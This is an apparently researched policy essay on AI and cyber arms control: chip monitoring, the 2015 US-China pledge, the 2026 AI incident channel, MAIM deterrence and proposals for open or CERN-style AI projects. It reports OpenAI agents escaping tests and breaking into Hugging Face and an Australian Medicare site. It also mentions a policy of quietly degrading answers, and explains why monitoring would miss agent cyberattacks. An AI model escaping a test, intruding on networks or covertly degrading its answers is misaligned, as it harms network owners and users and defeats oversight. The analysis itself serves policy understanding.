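This is the hardest claim to check, because an attack uses little computing power. If an hour on one chip costs $2, training a model with 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million. AISI's median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so the same money would pay for more than 800,000 such attacks.

At $2 an hour, $168 buys 84 hours on one chip. A data centre with 10,000 chips provides 240,000 chip-hours a day, so one attack would use about 0.035 percent of its daily capacity. If inspectors could account for that capacity to within 6 percent, as Dean and Larsen hope to do for companies, the remaining 6 percent would still be enough for about 170 attacks a day. Running a large model also takes far fewer chips than training one, so a state wouldn't need a data centre that size and could keep the chips in a building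 inspectors didn't know about.

Many of the proposed tools also target training rather than cyberattacks. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, inspectors could limit the speed of the connections between chips so that a site could run models but not train large ones. The power test is likewise meant to detect training, and inference counts as normal use. An AI agent breaking into a hospital's network is running inference, so the site would pass both checks.

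Chip features and network taps are the only methods in the plan by Baker and colleagues that might monitor small-scale use, because they show what a chip is running and what data it exchanges. But even an inspector who saw everything an AI agent did would still need to know whether the network's owner had consented, since that is the only difference between a legitimate security test and an attack.

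Classified military sites would be even harder to monitor. An army might let inspectors count its chips, and perhaps measure the electricity they use. It would not let them read its agents' logs, which would reveal the networks it had entered and the flaws it had used. Monitoring chips therefore doesn't resolve the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, because inspectors would need to see secret logs instead of secret exploits. The draft treaty allows different checks at sites that matter to national security, but it also requires owners to switch off chips when inspectors cannot get enough assurance about them. An army would surely demand the different checks and resist switching off its chips.

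In principle, a program run under confidential computing could search the logs and report only whether the army had broken the rule. The army would have to agree to the program in advance. Addresses on a forbidden list, such as those of foreign power companies, would be the easiest to search for. But an agent can reach a power company through rented servers in a third country, and the army could run its real operations on chips that it had never declared. A clean report would show only that the monitored chips had not contacted the listed addresses directly.

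### Which rules could chip monitoring support?

Monitoring chips and models is best suited to checking a limit on large training runs, like the one in the draft treaty. If the current methods mature, inspectors could plausibly detect a run that needed tens of thousands of chips. Detection would become harder every year unless the parties also slowed the improvement of chips and algorithms.

Monitoring could also support a capability rule such as the IDAIS red line on autonomous cyberattacks. Inspectors would use the chips to find out which large models a state had trained, then test each one. Such a rule could apply only to new models, because nobody could confirm that a state had deleted its last copy of an old one.

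Monitoring might also help verify a ban on passing capable models to militias or criminals. Baker and colleagues suggest encrypting a model so that only monitored chips could run it. A developer could then show that every copy was still where it should be. The method would have to be in place before any copy leaked, and it cannot work for a model whose weights are open.

Monitoring chips and models would do little to verify compliance with rules on protected targets, harmful effects or human approval. Those rules concern individual operations, so checking them would still depend on attribution.

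Even the limits on training would only delay the spread of a capability. Baker and colleagues think it is probably impossible to keep one out of reach indefinitely. They believe verification should be used to oversee the newest models so that defenders can use them before everyone else has similar ones. In cyber security, defenders would spend that time finding and repairing flaws. Whether a year or two would be enough depends largely on how quickly hospitals and power companies install the repairs.

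## What have limited agreements without inspection achieved?

Some agreements need no inspectors. Two leaders can promise not to target something, and each side's intelligence agencies can judge whether the other is keeping its word. The United States and China made such a promise in 2015, when they pledged not to steal trade secrets by hacking. Governments can also make a more limited agreement to warn each other when something goes wrong, as the United States and China did in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

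### The 2015 pledge against commercial theft

Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced in Washington on 25 September 2015 that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property through computer networks with the aim of giving companies or industries a competitive advantage. The pledge covered trade secrets and other confidential business information.

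Whether a theft broke the pledge depended on its purpose. A Chinese agency could steal the design of an American jet engine for the air force, but passing the same files to a maker of passenger aircraft would break the pledge. Both thefts would leave the same traces on the victim's servers, so investigators could not use those traces to tell whether the pledge had been broken. Because the pledge included the word "knowingly", a government could also say that its hackers had acted on their own.

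The two governments promised to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime investigations, hold high-level talks twice a year, and open a hotline for stalled requests, but neither gained any right to inspect the other.

*Red Line Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, is the best-known evidence on what happened next. FireEye examined 262 network compromises since early 2013, which it attributed to 72 groups based in China or serving Chinese state interests. The victims were in the United States in 182 cases and in 25 other countries in the remaining 80. FireEye counted more than 60 active compromises in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016, a fall of over 80 percent.

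Much of that fall came before the pledge and so had other causes. FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. Mandiant had publicly exposed the Chinese army's hacking unit in 2013, and American prosecutors charged five of its officers in May 2014. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and pursuing corrupt officials, which made it riskier for officers to hack for companies on the side. In the weeks before the 2015 summit, American officials also signalled that they were preparing sanctions over commercial hacking. FireEye attributed the decline to Chinese reforms, public exposure and American pressure.

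The count is also limited to intrusions FireEye knew about, so a drop could mean that hackers had become stealthier rather than stopped. It covers intrusions of every kind, while the pledge forbade only commercial theft. Intrusions also continued after the pledge. FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported attempts against American technology and drug companies beginning the day after the announcement.

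American officials later accused China of breaking the pledge. In November 2018, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond the pledge's bounds, but also that attacks had fallen dramatically after 2015. A month later, prosecutors charged two men with working with China's Ministry of State Security on a hacking campaign against technology companies in many countries. China denied the accusations. By then the United States had imposed tariffs on Chinese goods, partly over the theft of technology. The tariffs may have given China less reason to comply, since it could expect punishment either way, but they cannot explain the alleged hacking that came before them.

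The pledge probably reinforced a decline that exposure, prosecutions and the threat of sanctions had already started. Those pressures worked because victims could discover the theft and the American government was willing to punish it. Commercial theft is unusually easy to discover, since a company may notice that a foreign rival is selling its product. A power company gets no such clue if an AI agent stays in its network without disrupting anything.

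### How hotlines, alerts and protected targets work

Most agreements without inspection are confidence-building measures, limited steps that reduce the risk of misunderstanding. Governments can accept them easily because they reveal few secrets, so they largely avoid the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. But they do little to stop a government that wants to attack.

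A hotline gives two governments a fast, private way to talk, which prevents delays and the guesswork they cause. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of the Soviet leader's messages, and the two countries set up a direct link the following year. But a hotline only helps if both sides are willing to use it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. A hotline may also be too slow if two automated systems can retaliate within seconds, as the Fudan scholar Jiang fears, because the damage could come before officials have time to talk.

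An incident notification agreement requires the side that caused an incident to report it without waiting to be asked. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about any accident or unauthorised act that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war, because one side could mistake the other's accident for an attack. An AI agent that escapes from a test could cause the same mistake. But the agreement has to define which incidents count, and the side receiving an alert has to believe that it is not an excuse for a deliberate attack.

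A pledge to spare certain targets restrains deliberate attacks by governments. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, so neither air force can claim it didn't know what it was bombing. This keeps a limited conflict from growing, as it could if one side hit something the other could not tolerate losing.

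The same method could protect power grids and hospitals from cyber operations. Listing them would reveal little, because most of their locations are public. But an air raid on a reactor is obvious, while an intrusion into a grid's control system may go unnoticed for years. A state could secretly break such a pledge, so the pledge would work better against attacks that cause damage than against intrusions that only secure access for later use.

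### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

American and Chinese officials held a round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Official talks devoted to AI then lapsed until well into Donald Trump's second term.

Cyber operations were part of the case for reviving debate on AI guardrails. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), published just before the Beijing summit in May, pointed out that the United States and China each had an interest in stopping the other from using AI tools against it and in keeping rogue systems from escaping control. It was less clear that either would trust the other to follow a rule. After the summit, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails".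 Asked which ones, he answered "guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to QOSHE's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails with Xi* (2026). The Next Web, a technology news site, took his remarks as a signal about procedure more than a policy announcement.

The American plans became more specific in September. *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle, cites an anonymous source who said the United States wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. According to the source, the United States had also floated the idea of asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. The story reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was expected to lead talks in the middle of the month, but a White House official said no such meeting was planned.

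Asking companies to police themselves would partly help, because they can see when their own models are being misused, but it would not cover models that an army runs on its own hardware. Each government might also suspect the other's companies of reporting on its spies.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Trump said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). American officials had already announced plans for an incident line, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026).

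The governments then published short statements with almost the same content. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for SI incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue was to take place "by November 2026". According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), China's State Council referred instead to an AI dialogue and AI incidents, and put the next exchange "in November 2026". *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, matches the State Council's version.

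"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement doesn't use it. The difference may be only a matter of wording, but the two sides would need to agree on a definition before deciding which systems the channel covers.

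They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, but China's one-page statement gave little detail. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the summit produced no major breakthroughs. It quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability last.

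Within days, Trump sounded much less interested. On 29 September he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* (2026).

### What happened in Shenzhen?

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan in a speech on 10 November (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He said the Shenzhen meeting between Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping them under human control. Each government would also be able to alert the other directly to serious incidents. China's public summary of the dialogue did not list these topics.

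On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the United States announced further limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. This did not breach the September agreement, which does not cover chips, but it affects the prospects for any larger bargain. Belfield's plan would offer countries chips in return for accepting inspection, while export controls withhold chips whether or not a country accepts inspection. China has less reason to open its data centres if it expects to lose access to chips anyway, although the controls could also give Washington something to trade later.

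Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November and also discussed farm exports, Iran and Taiwan. According to China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control, and Trump called for more cooperation on super intelligence. The account announces no rule and does not mention a round of the dialogue.

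BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) attributes the phrase "minimum guardrails" to a Trump interview with NBC. Trump reportedly said that he and Xi thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, but "we didn't get into the definition". These may not be his exact words, because BigGo's text was probably translated out of English and back. It quotes him as telling Xi that China has "limitless demand" for American crops, while *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) gives the phrase as "insatiable appetite".

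A second interview is better documented. The White House's *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026) confirms that Trump spoke live to Fox News from Shenzhen. In that interview, he said that he and Xi both favoured safety rules for AI and would work on "reasonable" ones, according to Nieuws.nl's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels* (2026). The same week, he told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety rules* (2026). Wanting a two-country deal while opposing a global one is consistent, but it is hard to reconcile with what he said on 29 September.

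There is no good public evidence that the November round took place. Two days before the leaders met, the governments had not announced a separate date for it. Officials may have held it quietly in Shenzhen, or may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. Either way, it has produced no published rule, definition or alert procedure. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

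### What the incident channel leaves out

The U.S. and Chinese governments have not said what counts as a reportable incident, who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could still misread a technical fault as an attack.

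The threshold for reporting an incident is hard to set. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, but breaks into a Chinese bank and copies some files. If only serious damage counts, the United States need not report it, and China may find an unexplained American intruder in its banking system. A rule covering every unauthorised entry would require a report, but it would also cover deliberate espionage. Neither government will report its own spies, so both would want an exception for authorised operations. China could then infer very little from American silence, because the intruder might be a spy or an escaped agent that the Americans had not yet noticed was missing.

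The second possibility is realistic because a government can report only what it knows, and OpenAI took a week after the July break-in ended to link it to its own agents. For a channel to be useful, companies would therefore need to report escapes quickly to their own governments, and the victim would need a way to ask first, by sending technical details and requesting a reply within hours. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow whom EconoTimes also cites, suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even that.

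The published statements do not ban or limit any military use of AI. Either army could send an AI agent into the other's power grid without breaking the September agreement, and it would not have to disclose this. The channel is meant for accidents and misunderstandings. The 2015 pledge had gaps, but unlike the September agreement, it did prohibit something.

### Does a small agreement lead to a larger one?

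Supporters of such steps can point to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August. Officials who deal with each other regularly learn whom to call and how the other side uses terms. Setting up an AI channel could likewise complete some of the work needed for a treaty, because negotiators would have to define an AI incident for both.

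But the hotline alone did not make the test ban possible. Both followed the fright of the Cuban missile crisis, and the ban covered tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Better communication would not make a secret cyber operation easier to detect.

The 2015 pledge is a less encouraging precedent. Its ministerial talks took place three times, the Trump administration reorganised them in 2017, and they soon lapsed without leading to any limits on military operations. The Geneva talks of 2024 also had no second round under Biden. Such agreements depend heavily on the leaders who make them, and governments can abandon them with few consequences.

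A more serious risk is that a weak agreement could take the place of a strong one. Leaders who have announced a channel can tell worried voters that they have dealt with the problem, and officials may spend years arguing over its procedures. For now, though, there is no stronger agreement to displace. The United States opposes binding rules on military AI at the UN, and Trump went into the September summit wanting no new guardrails. A channel that prevents one dangerous misunderstanding is worth having even if no stronger agreement follows.

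It should be clear fairly soon whether the two governments' effort will produce practical results. If they publish a threshold, name the people on duty and rehearse an alert, negotiators will have a working arrangement that they could extend to protected targets. Announcing only further dialogues would support the sceptics' view.

### What about everyone else?

Other countries gain if the channel prevents a conflict between the two strongest AI powers, but they do not get the alerts and have no say in what counts as an incident. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a website that publishes statistics on Australia's Medicare health system during an internal exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone's personal records had been accessed. A two-country channel would not have required the United States to tell Australia. Australia, a close ally, has other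 ways of finding out, but a country without such ties might learn of a similar intrusion only from its own technicians.

A wider arrangement could build on existing ones. By 2016, the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which include the United States and Russia but not China, had adopted 16 voluntary measures on cyber security, including naming contacts for emergencies. The UN has its own directory of contacts. Governments could agree to use either set of contacts to alert each other to AI incidents.

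The 2015 pledge also spread quickly. Britain obtained a similar promise from China the following month, and the G20 leaders endorsed the rule against commercial theft in November 2015. A bilateral AI agreement could spread the same way, but the United States and China would first have to agree on a rule for others to adopt.

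## Why do some want AI developed openly and not by the military?

Because there is no agreement on what armies may do with AI, much depends on who builds the strongest models and who can observe their work. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. The programme would be modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret, army-run effort that built the first atomic bombs. Critics of such a programme often call for "open" development, but they use the word in four ways.

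### Four meanings of "open"

Some who want AI developed openly mean open weights, which let anyone with the hardware run a model, alter it and strip out its safeguards. The investor Albert Wenger goes furthest in *We Need Actually Open AI Now More than Ever*, a post on his blog Continuations. He wants many superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than people, with the research, data and systems behind them available to everyone. Large companies have become more cautious about openness. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta had published the weights of its Llama models, wrote in July 2025 that it must be "careful about what we choose to open-source", according to *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (Nolan, 2025).

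Others use "open" to mean that research is published. A laboratory can explain its methods and results without releasing the finished model. Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, argued for this in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026). He wants a "research commons" that would give scientists from many institutions enough computing power to work at the frontier, but he rejects "openness at all costs".

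A third group wants a civilian project that the public can scrutinise, whether or not it publishes its models. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, propose modelling an American project on the Apollo Moon programme. Neither writer is hostile to the armed forces, and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. In 2023, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders proposed a "public option", in which federal agencies would build widely reusable models under political oversight (Schneier, in *On the Need for an AI Public Option*).

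Finally, "open" can describe a project that several countries share. These plans are often modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, sketches a potentially global version. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues) proposes a European one. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that have real AI talent and resources but are too small to keep up individually with the United States and China.

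| Proposal | Who would run it? | What happens to the strongest models? |
|---|---|---|
| Wenger | Many developers, governed in the open | Everyone gets them |
| Konwinski | Universities, companies and public bodies | Researchers get access; public release left open |
| Schneier and Sanders | US federal agencies | Others can build on them; release of weights left open |
| Chessen and Martell | The US government, under civilian leadership | The project guards them against theft |
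| Brundage | A coalition of companies and countries | The project guards them and shares weaker versions |
| Juijn and colleagues | The EU, possibly with partners | The project closes them if they become dangerous |
| Abecassis and colleagues | The bridge powers | Members probably license them |

Only Wenger clearly wants to publish the strongest models. Most of the others want open institutions, but several of those institutions would restrict access to their best work.

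Military funding and secrecy don't always go together, so an argument against secrecy isn't automatically an argument against the military. Konwinski's main example of openness is the internet, which grew out of a research network that the Pentagon paid for. Private companies build most of today's leading models for civilian customers, yet publish few details of how they do it.

### Can outsiders find errors that secrecy hides?

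Konwinski argues for open research on the grounds that people who build complicated systems overlook some of their own mistakes. Outsiders with different training will catch some of these, but only in work they can see, so a secret project will leave more of its errors uncorrected. He writes that safety is "error correction," not "secrecy," and points to medicine and aviation, which became safer because talented people could openly challenge common assumptions.

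AI researchers already face a version of this problem. Brundage notes that those trying to understand how models work internally can either study open models, which are somewhat behind the best ones, or join a company and study its latest model in private. As a result, outsiders who might notice a danger in the best models are often studying weaker ones.

But outsiders can examine a model without its developer publishing it. Brundage suggests giving scientists on-site access or special remote connections, and having rival companies test one another's models. OpenAI let outside investigators onto its premises after its agents broke into Hugging Face, although it limited what they could look into. Similarly, aviation accident investigators publish what went wrong, while manufacturers keep most of their designs private. Konwinski's argument therefore supports outside inspection more strongly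 than it supports publishing everything. An army could also let in a few trusted scientists, but they might not be free to warn the public about what they found.

Open publication has a serious drawback for anyone worried about military AI, because it helps every military. A paper on cheaper training is as useful to an army's laboratory as to a university. Published weights are even more useful, because a cyber unit can run the model on its own computers, where no company can monitor it. Abecassis and colleagues mention that Meta's licence for Llama prohibits most military uses. A licence may deter a defence contractor that fears a lawsuit, but it is unlikely to stop a secret unit in another country. Publication also can't be undone, as Brundage points out, so a developer that later discovers a dangerous capability in its model can't withdraw it.

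### Who ends up with the power?

One argument for open development is that democracy depends on spreading power widely, while a secret, centralised project would put control of an extremely powerful technology in very few hands. Chessen and Martell conclude that such a project would damage democracy and public trust, and that people would be slow to use AI they didn't trust. They compare it with American nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in 70 years but is still associated with the bomb. The comparison is loose, since high costs and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl also limited the growth of nuclear power.

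Konwinski and Schneier are more worried about companies than armies. Konwinski cites an Anthropic policy under which its product could quietly give worse answers when a user seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected, but Konwinski thinks the company should never have assumed the decision was its to make. Schneier and Sanders likewise argue that a public programme could respond to voters, while a technology company serves its own interests.

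A supporter of state control could use this argument for the opposite side, since generals in a democracy answer to elected politicians, unlike the heads of AI companies. Schneier and Sanders admit that the US government isn't fully transparent or perfect at protecting people's data, and that a public programme might innovate more slowly, but they think broader access would be worth these drawbacks. Public ownership spreads power only where the public can control its government. Their own description of China, where the state directs favoured companies to build surveillance tools, shows how harmful state control can be where the public can't.

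Wenger wants many superintelligences rather than reliance on a single owner, however well supervised, because he fears that nothing could stop a lone superintelligence. If one attacked, he hopes the others would block it. If each of the others independently had a 10 percent chance of stopping an attack, it would take 22 of them to get a 90 percent chance that at least one succeeds, because 0.9²² is just under 0.1. He concludes that having no superintelligences would be safest, though he thinks that is out of reach, and that having exactly one would be most dangerous.

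This calculation counts each new system as a possible defender, but a new system could also attack. If each of n systems has the same small probability q of attacking, and each of the others has a probability h of stopping the attack, the expected number of successful attacks is nq(1 − h)ⁿ⁻¹. The table shows how this number changes as systems are added, with the value for a single system set to 1.

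| Number of systems | Each stops an attack 10% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 0.02 | almost 0 |
| 23 | 2.3 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 35 | 0.97 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

A second system makes things safer only if it has a better than even chance of stopping the first. If that chance is 10 percent, the danger nearly quadruples as systems are added before it starts to fall, and it doesn't drop below its starting level until there are 35 systems. Real systems also would not be independent. If most of them descended from the same published model, they would probably share its weaknesses, and an attack that beat one could beat them all.

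Wenger has another reason for wanting many systems, which this formula leaves out. Superintelligences that developed at the same time would have to share the world's resources, so each would control less than a single one could. That might make any single attack less dangerous, but nobody knows by how much. His argument for having many systems depends on defence being fairly easy, which he hasn't shown.

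### Is a weapons programme the wrong model?

Chessen and Martell think a country gains more from spreading AI through hospitals, schools and businesses than from reaching a military milestone first, because AI, unlike the Manhattan Project, has many purposes, most of them civilian. They estimate that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4 percent of US output a year, equivalent to $100 billion a year now. The Apollo-style AI programme they propose would spend money on that scale in areas including AI education, health care, cyber defence, safety research and power stations.

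Joon Baek, a software engineer, argues in an essay for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, that the Manhattan Project also depended on a government monopoly that does not exist for AI. Governments controlled both the materials and the knowledge needed for a bomb, whereas companies and open-source programmers have done much of the work on AI. By Baek's 2023 figures, the Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's money, while Google had spent about $200 billion on AI research in a decade.

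A civilian programme would not necessarily keep AI away from armies. Chessen and Martell themselves say that Apollo's guidance and propulsion technology served both civilian and military purposes. An army could use a general model without even having to convert it. The two OpenAI models that beat AISI's hardest cyber range were commercial, and an army could buy or copy their equivalents from a civilian programme.

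Civilian managers would still affect what the programme worked on. They would probably spend more on medicine and less on tasks such as hiding an agent inside a foreign network, and they could publish results that an army would classify. An army that received their models would have to do the specifically military work itself, but recent agents are good enough that this may not delay it for long.

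### Would rivals feel any safer?

Chessen and Martell also fear that a Manhattan-style project would start a militarised race with China. They think the United States might not win, because China can build power stations and data centres so quickly. They want American diplomats to present AGI as a peaceful scientific project instead.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect worse than a race. The authors are the director of the Center for AI Safety, a former head of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they think rivals would attack it before it finished. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from a think tank on AI policy, reduces the argument to three premises:

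1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. China will therefore sabotage the American project to prevent this.
3. The United States will back down instead of risking a world war.

If all three are true, the United States will not develop superintelligence by itself.

None of these premises involves an army. China would fear what a superintelligence could do, and one built by a civilian agency could do the same things. In a later essay, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja (2025) write that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. On this view, a civilian programme that got far enough ahead would be just as provocative as a military one.

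Apollo is also an odd symbol of reassurance, since the United States ran it as a race against the Soviet Union. Chessen and Martell recommend their version partly as a way to achieve the Trump administration's goal of AI dominance, and Chinese officials can read that recommendation. Openness might calm a rival that would otherwise overestimate the project, but it would confirm the rival's fears if the project really was far ahead.

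Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a Manhattan Project for AI but, unlike Wenger, they reject the unrestricted release of powerful models' weights, because terrorists and criminals could use them to break into networks or design viruses. They want states to protect dangerous models from theft and to rely on the threat of sabotage to stop any one state from gaining a decisive lead. They call this deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy.

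### What would a ban on cyberattacks do to this threat?

Under MAIM, a state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would start by spying on it. The state could then secretly interfere with the rival's training runs, openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, and as a last resort bomb the building. Most of the steps short of physical force are cyber operations. Hendrycks and Khoja want each side to explain this sequence to the other in advance, so that a limited attack works as a warning.

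The wording of a cyber agreement would determine how much of the threat it removed. A rule protecting energy, finance and health care, like the one Jiang proposes, would cover the power station but not necessarily the data centre. Brad Smith's Digital Geneva Convention would also protect technology companies, a group that includes most of the likely targets. A ban on entering power companies' networks would prevent a state from preparing the attack, since it would usually need access long before a crisis.

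A state that kept such promises would be left with spying, diplomatic pressure and bombs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a similar problem that could arise without any treaty. If AI projects became very hard to sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. A government might then have to choose between starting a war and letting its rival win.

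The two strategies also differ in whether they depend on attribution. A cyber agreement works only if attackers expect to be identified, whereas MAIM, according to Hendrycks and Khoja, works even if they aren't, because anonymous sabotage still slows the project down. They expect sabotage to become more accepted as governments realise what superintelligence could do, while supporters of a cyber agreement are trying to make the same kind of attack less acceptable.

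Negotiators could exempt attacks on superintelligence projects, but somebody would have to decide which projects qualified. A data centre that trains a frontier model may also host a hospital's records, and an attacker could call almost any large data centre a threat. Inspections of the kind that Baker and colleagues propose could replace sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja support inspections, but argue that states have little reason to accept them unless someone can credibly threaten to disrupt a project that breaks the rules. Trade penalties might provide some of that pressure, though perhaps not enough against a government that expected superintelligence to make it unbeatable.

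The loss matters less if MAIM wouldn't work anyway. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, a nuclear attack, while nobody can say exactly when AI research becomes intolerable. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that considers superintelligence extremely dangerous, also finds that the proposal doesn't meet the usual conditions for stable deterrence. RAND researchers, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, raised a different problem. If a state would lose its AI programme by continuing and have to give it up by obeying, the threat adds little reason to obey.

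Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they do name a trigger, the moment AI systems begin developing their successors without people. They add that vague threats can work, and that the United States has never said exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. They also note that a state preparing for sabotage must spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. These replies make MAIM more plausible as a way to slow a race than to stop one, and *Against racing to AGI* reaches much the same conclusion. A ban on cyberattacks would reduce that delay, but it would also make dangerous misunderstandings less likely, since a government that finds an intruder in a power plant next to a data centre can't be sure which of them is the target.

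### How would a "CERN for AI" work?

A shared project might avoid sabotage by giving potential saboteurs a share in it. CERN is an encouraging precedent. European governments have funded it jointly since the 1950s, and its founding convention excludes military work and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them available. The AI proposals are much more likely to include shared funding than either of those rules.

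Juijn and colleagues give the most detailed budget, €31.5 billion over three years. About €13 billion would buy 200,000 of Nvidia's advanced chip units, and the rest would pay for the connections between them, buildings, energy, running costs and 3,000 staff. The project's researchers would work at one site. Its computers would be housed at one to five sites, because spreading the chips across every member country would make training too inefficient. The money could come from joint EU borrowing, or from the European Commission, governments and companies together. Members would hold something like shares in the results.

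Abecassis and colleagues would let members contribute money, chips, data or staff, and might base each member's rights to use the models on how much it contributes. They estimate that the leading computing cluster will cost about $21 billion to build by 2028, too much for any bridge power to keep up with alone. They are encouraged that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who have already moved to the United States, so the partnership would have to persuade many of them to return.

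Governance is the least developed part of these plans. Juijn and colleagues name the leaders they want for science, infrastructure and politics, but leave voting and national representation to a later paper. Abecassis and colleagues would have appointed managers run the project under government supervision, so that members don't have to agree on every decision. A consensus rule like the one in the UN cyber talks would badly slow a laboratory trying to keep up with OpenAI.

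Brundage has thought more about abuse of power. He would put the computers and models under one organisation but have many people share the decisions about them. High-stakes choices would need approval from a wide range of people, and randomly selected citizens might make some of them. He wants strong protection for whistleblowers and clear rules about who can change a model's behaviour. He warns that a member with its own secret project could use its vote to slow the shared one down.

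His plan would first bring the project's security to level 5, the highest on the think tank RAND's scale for protecting model weights. At that level, the project could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Only then would members combine their work on safety, followed by their work on making models more capable. Juijn and colleagues would begin with lower security, at level 1 or 2 for most research and level 3 or 4 for dangerous models and sensitive information. Level 4 should stop most ordinary state operations, but not a determined effort by a leading cyber power, which a successful project could expect to face. Juijn and colleagues accept that the project might need level 5 later.

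### How much of the work would be open, or civilian?

Less of the work would be open as the models improved. Juijn and colleagues would publish and share work freely in the lower tier, and move any model above a set danger level into the upper one. A model that could break into a hardened company network by itself would surely belong there. Brundage would keep his strongest models on the project's own computers, let people use them remotely, and perhaps publish weaker ones. He insists the organisation should be open about its rules and conduct while keeping the weights secret. Abecassis and colleagues would let the founding members decide how to release models, but assume licences for illustration.

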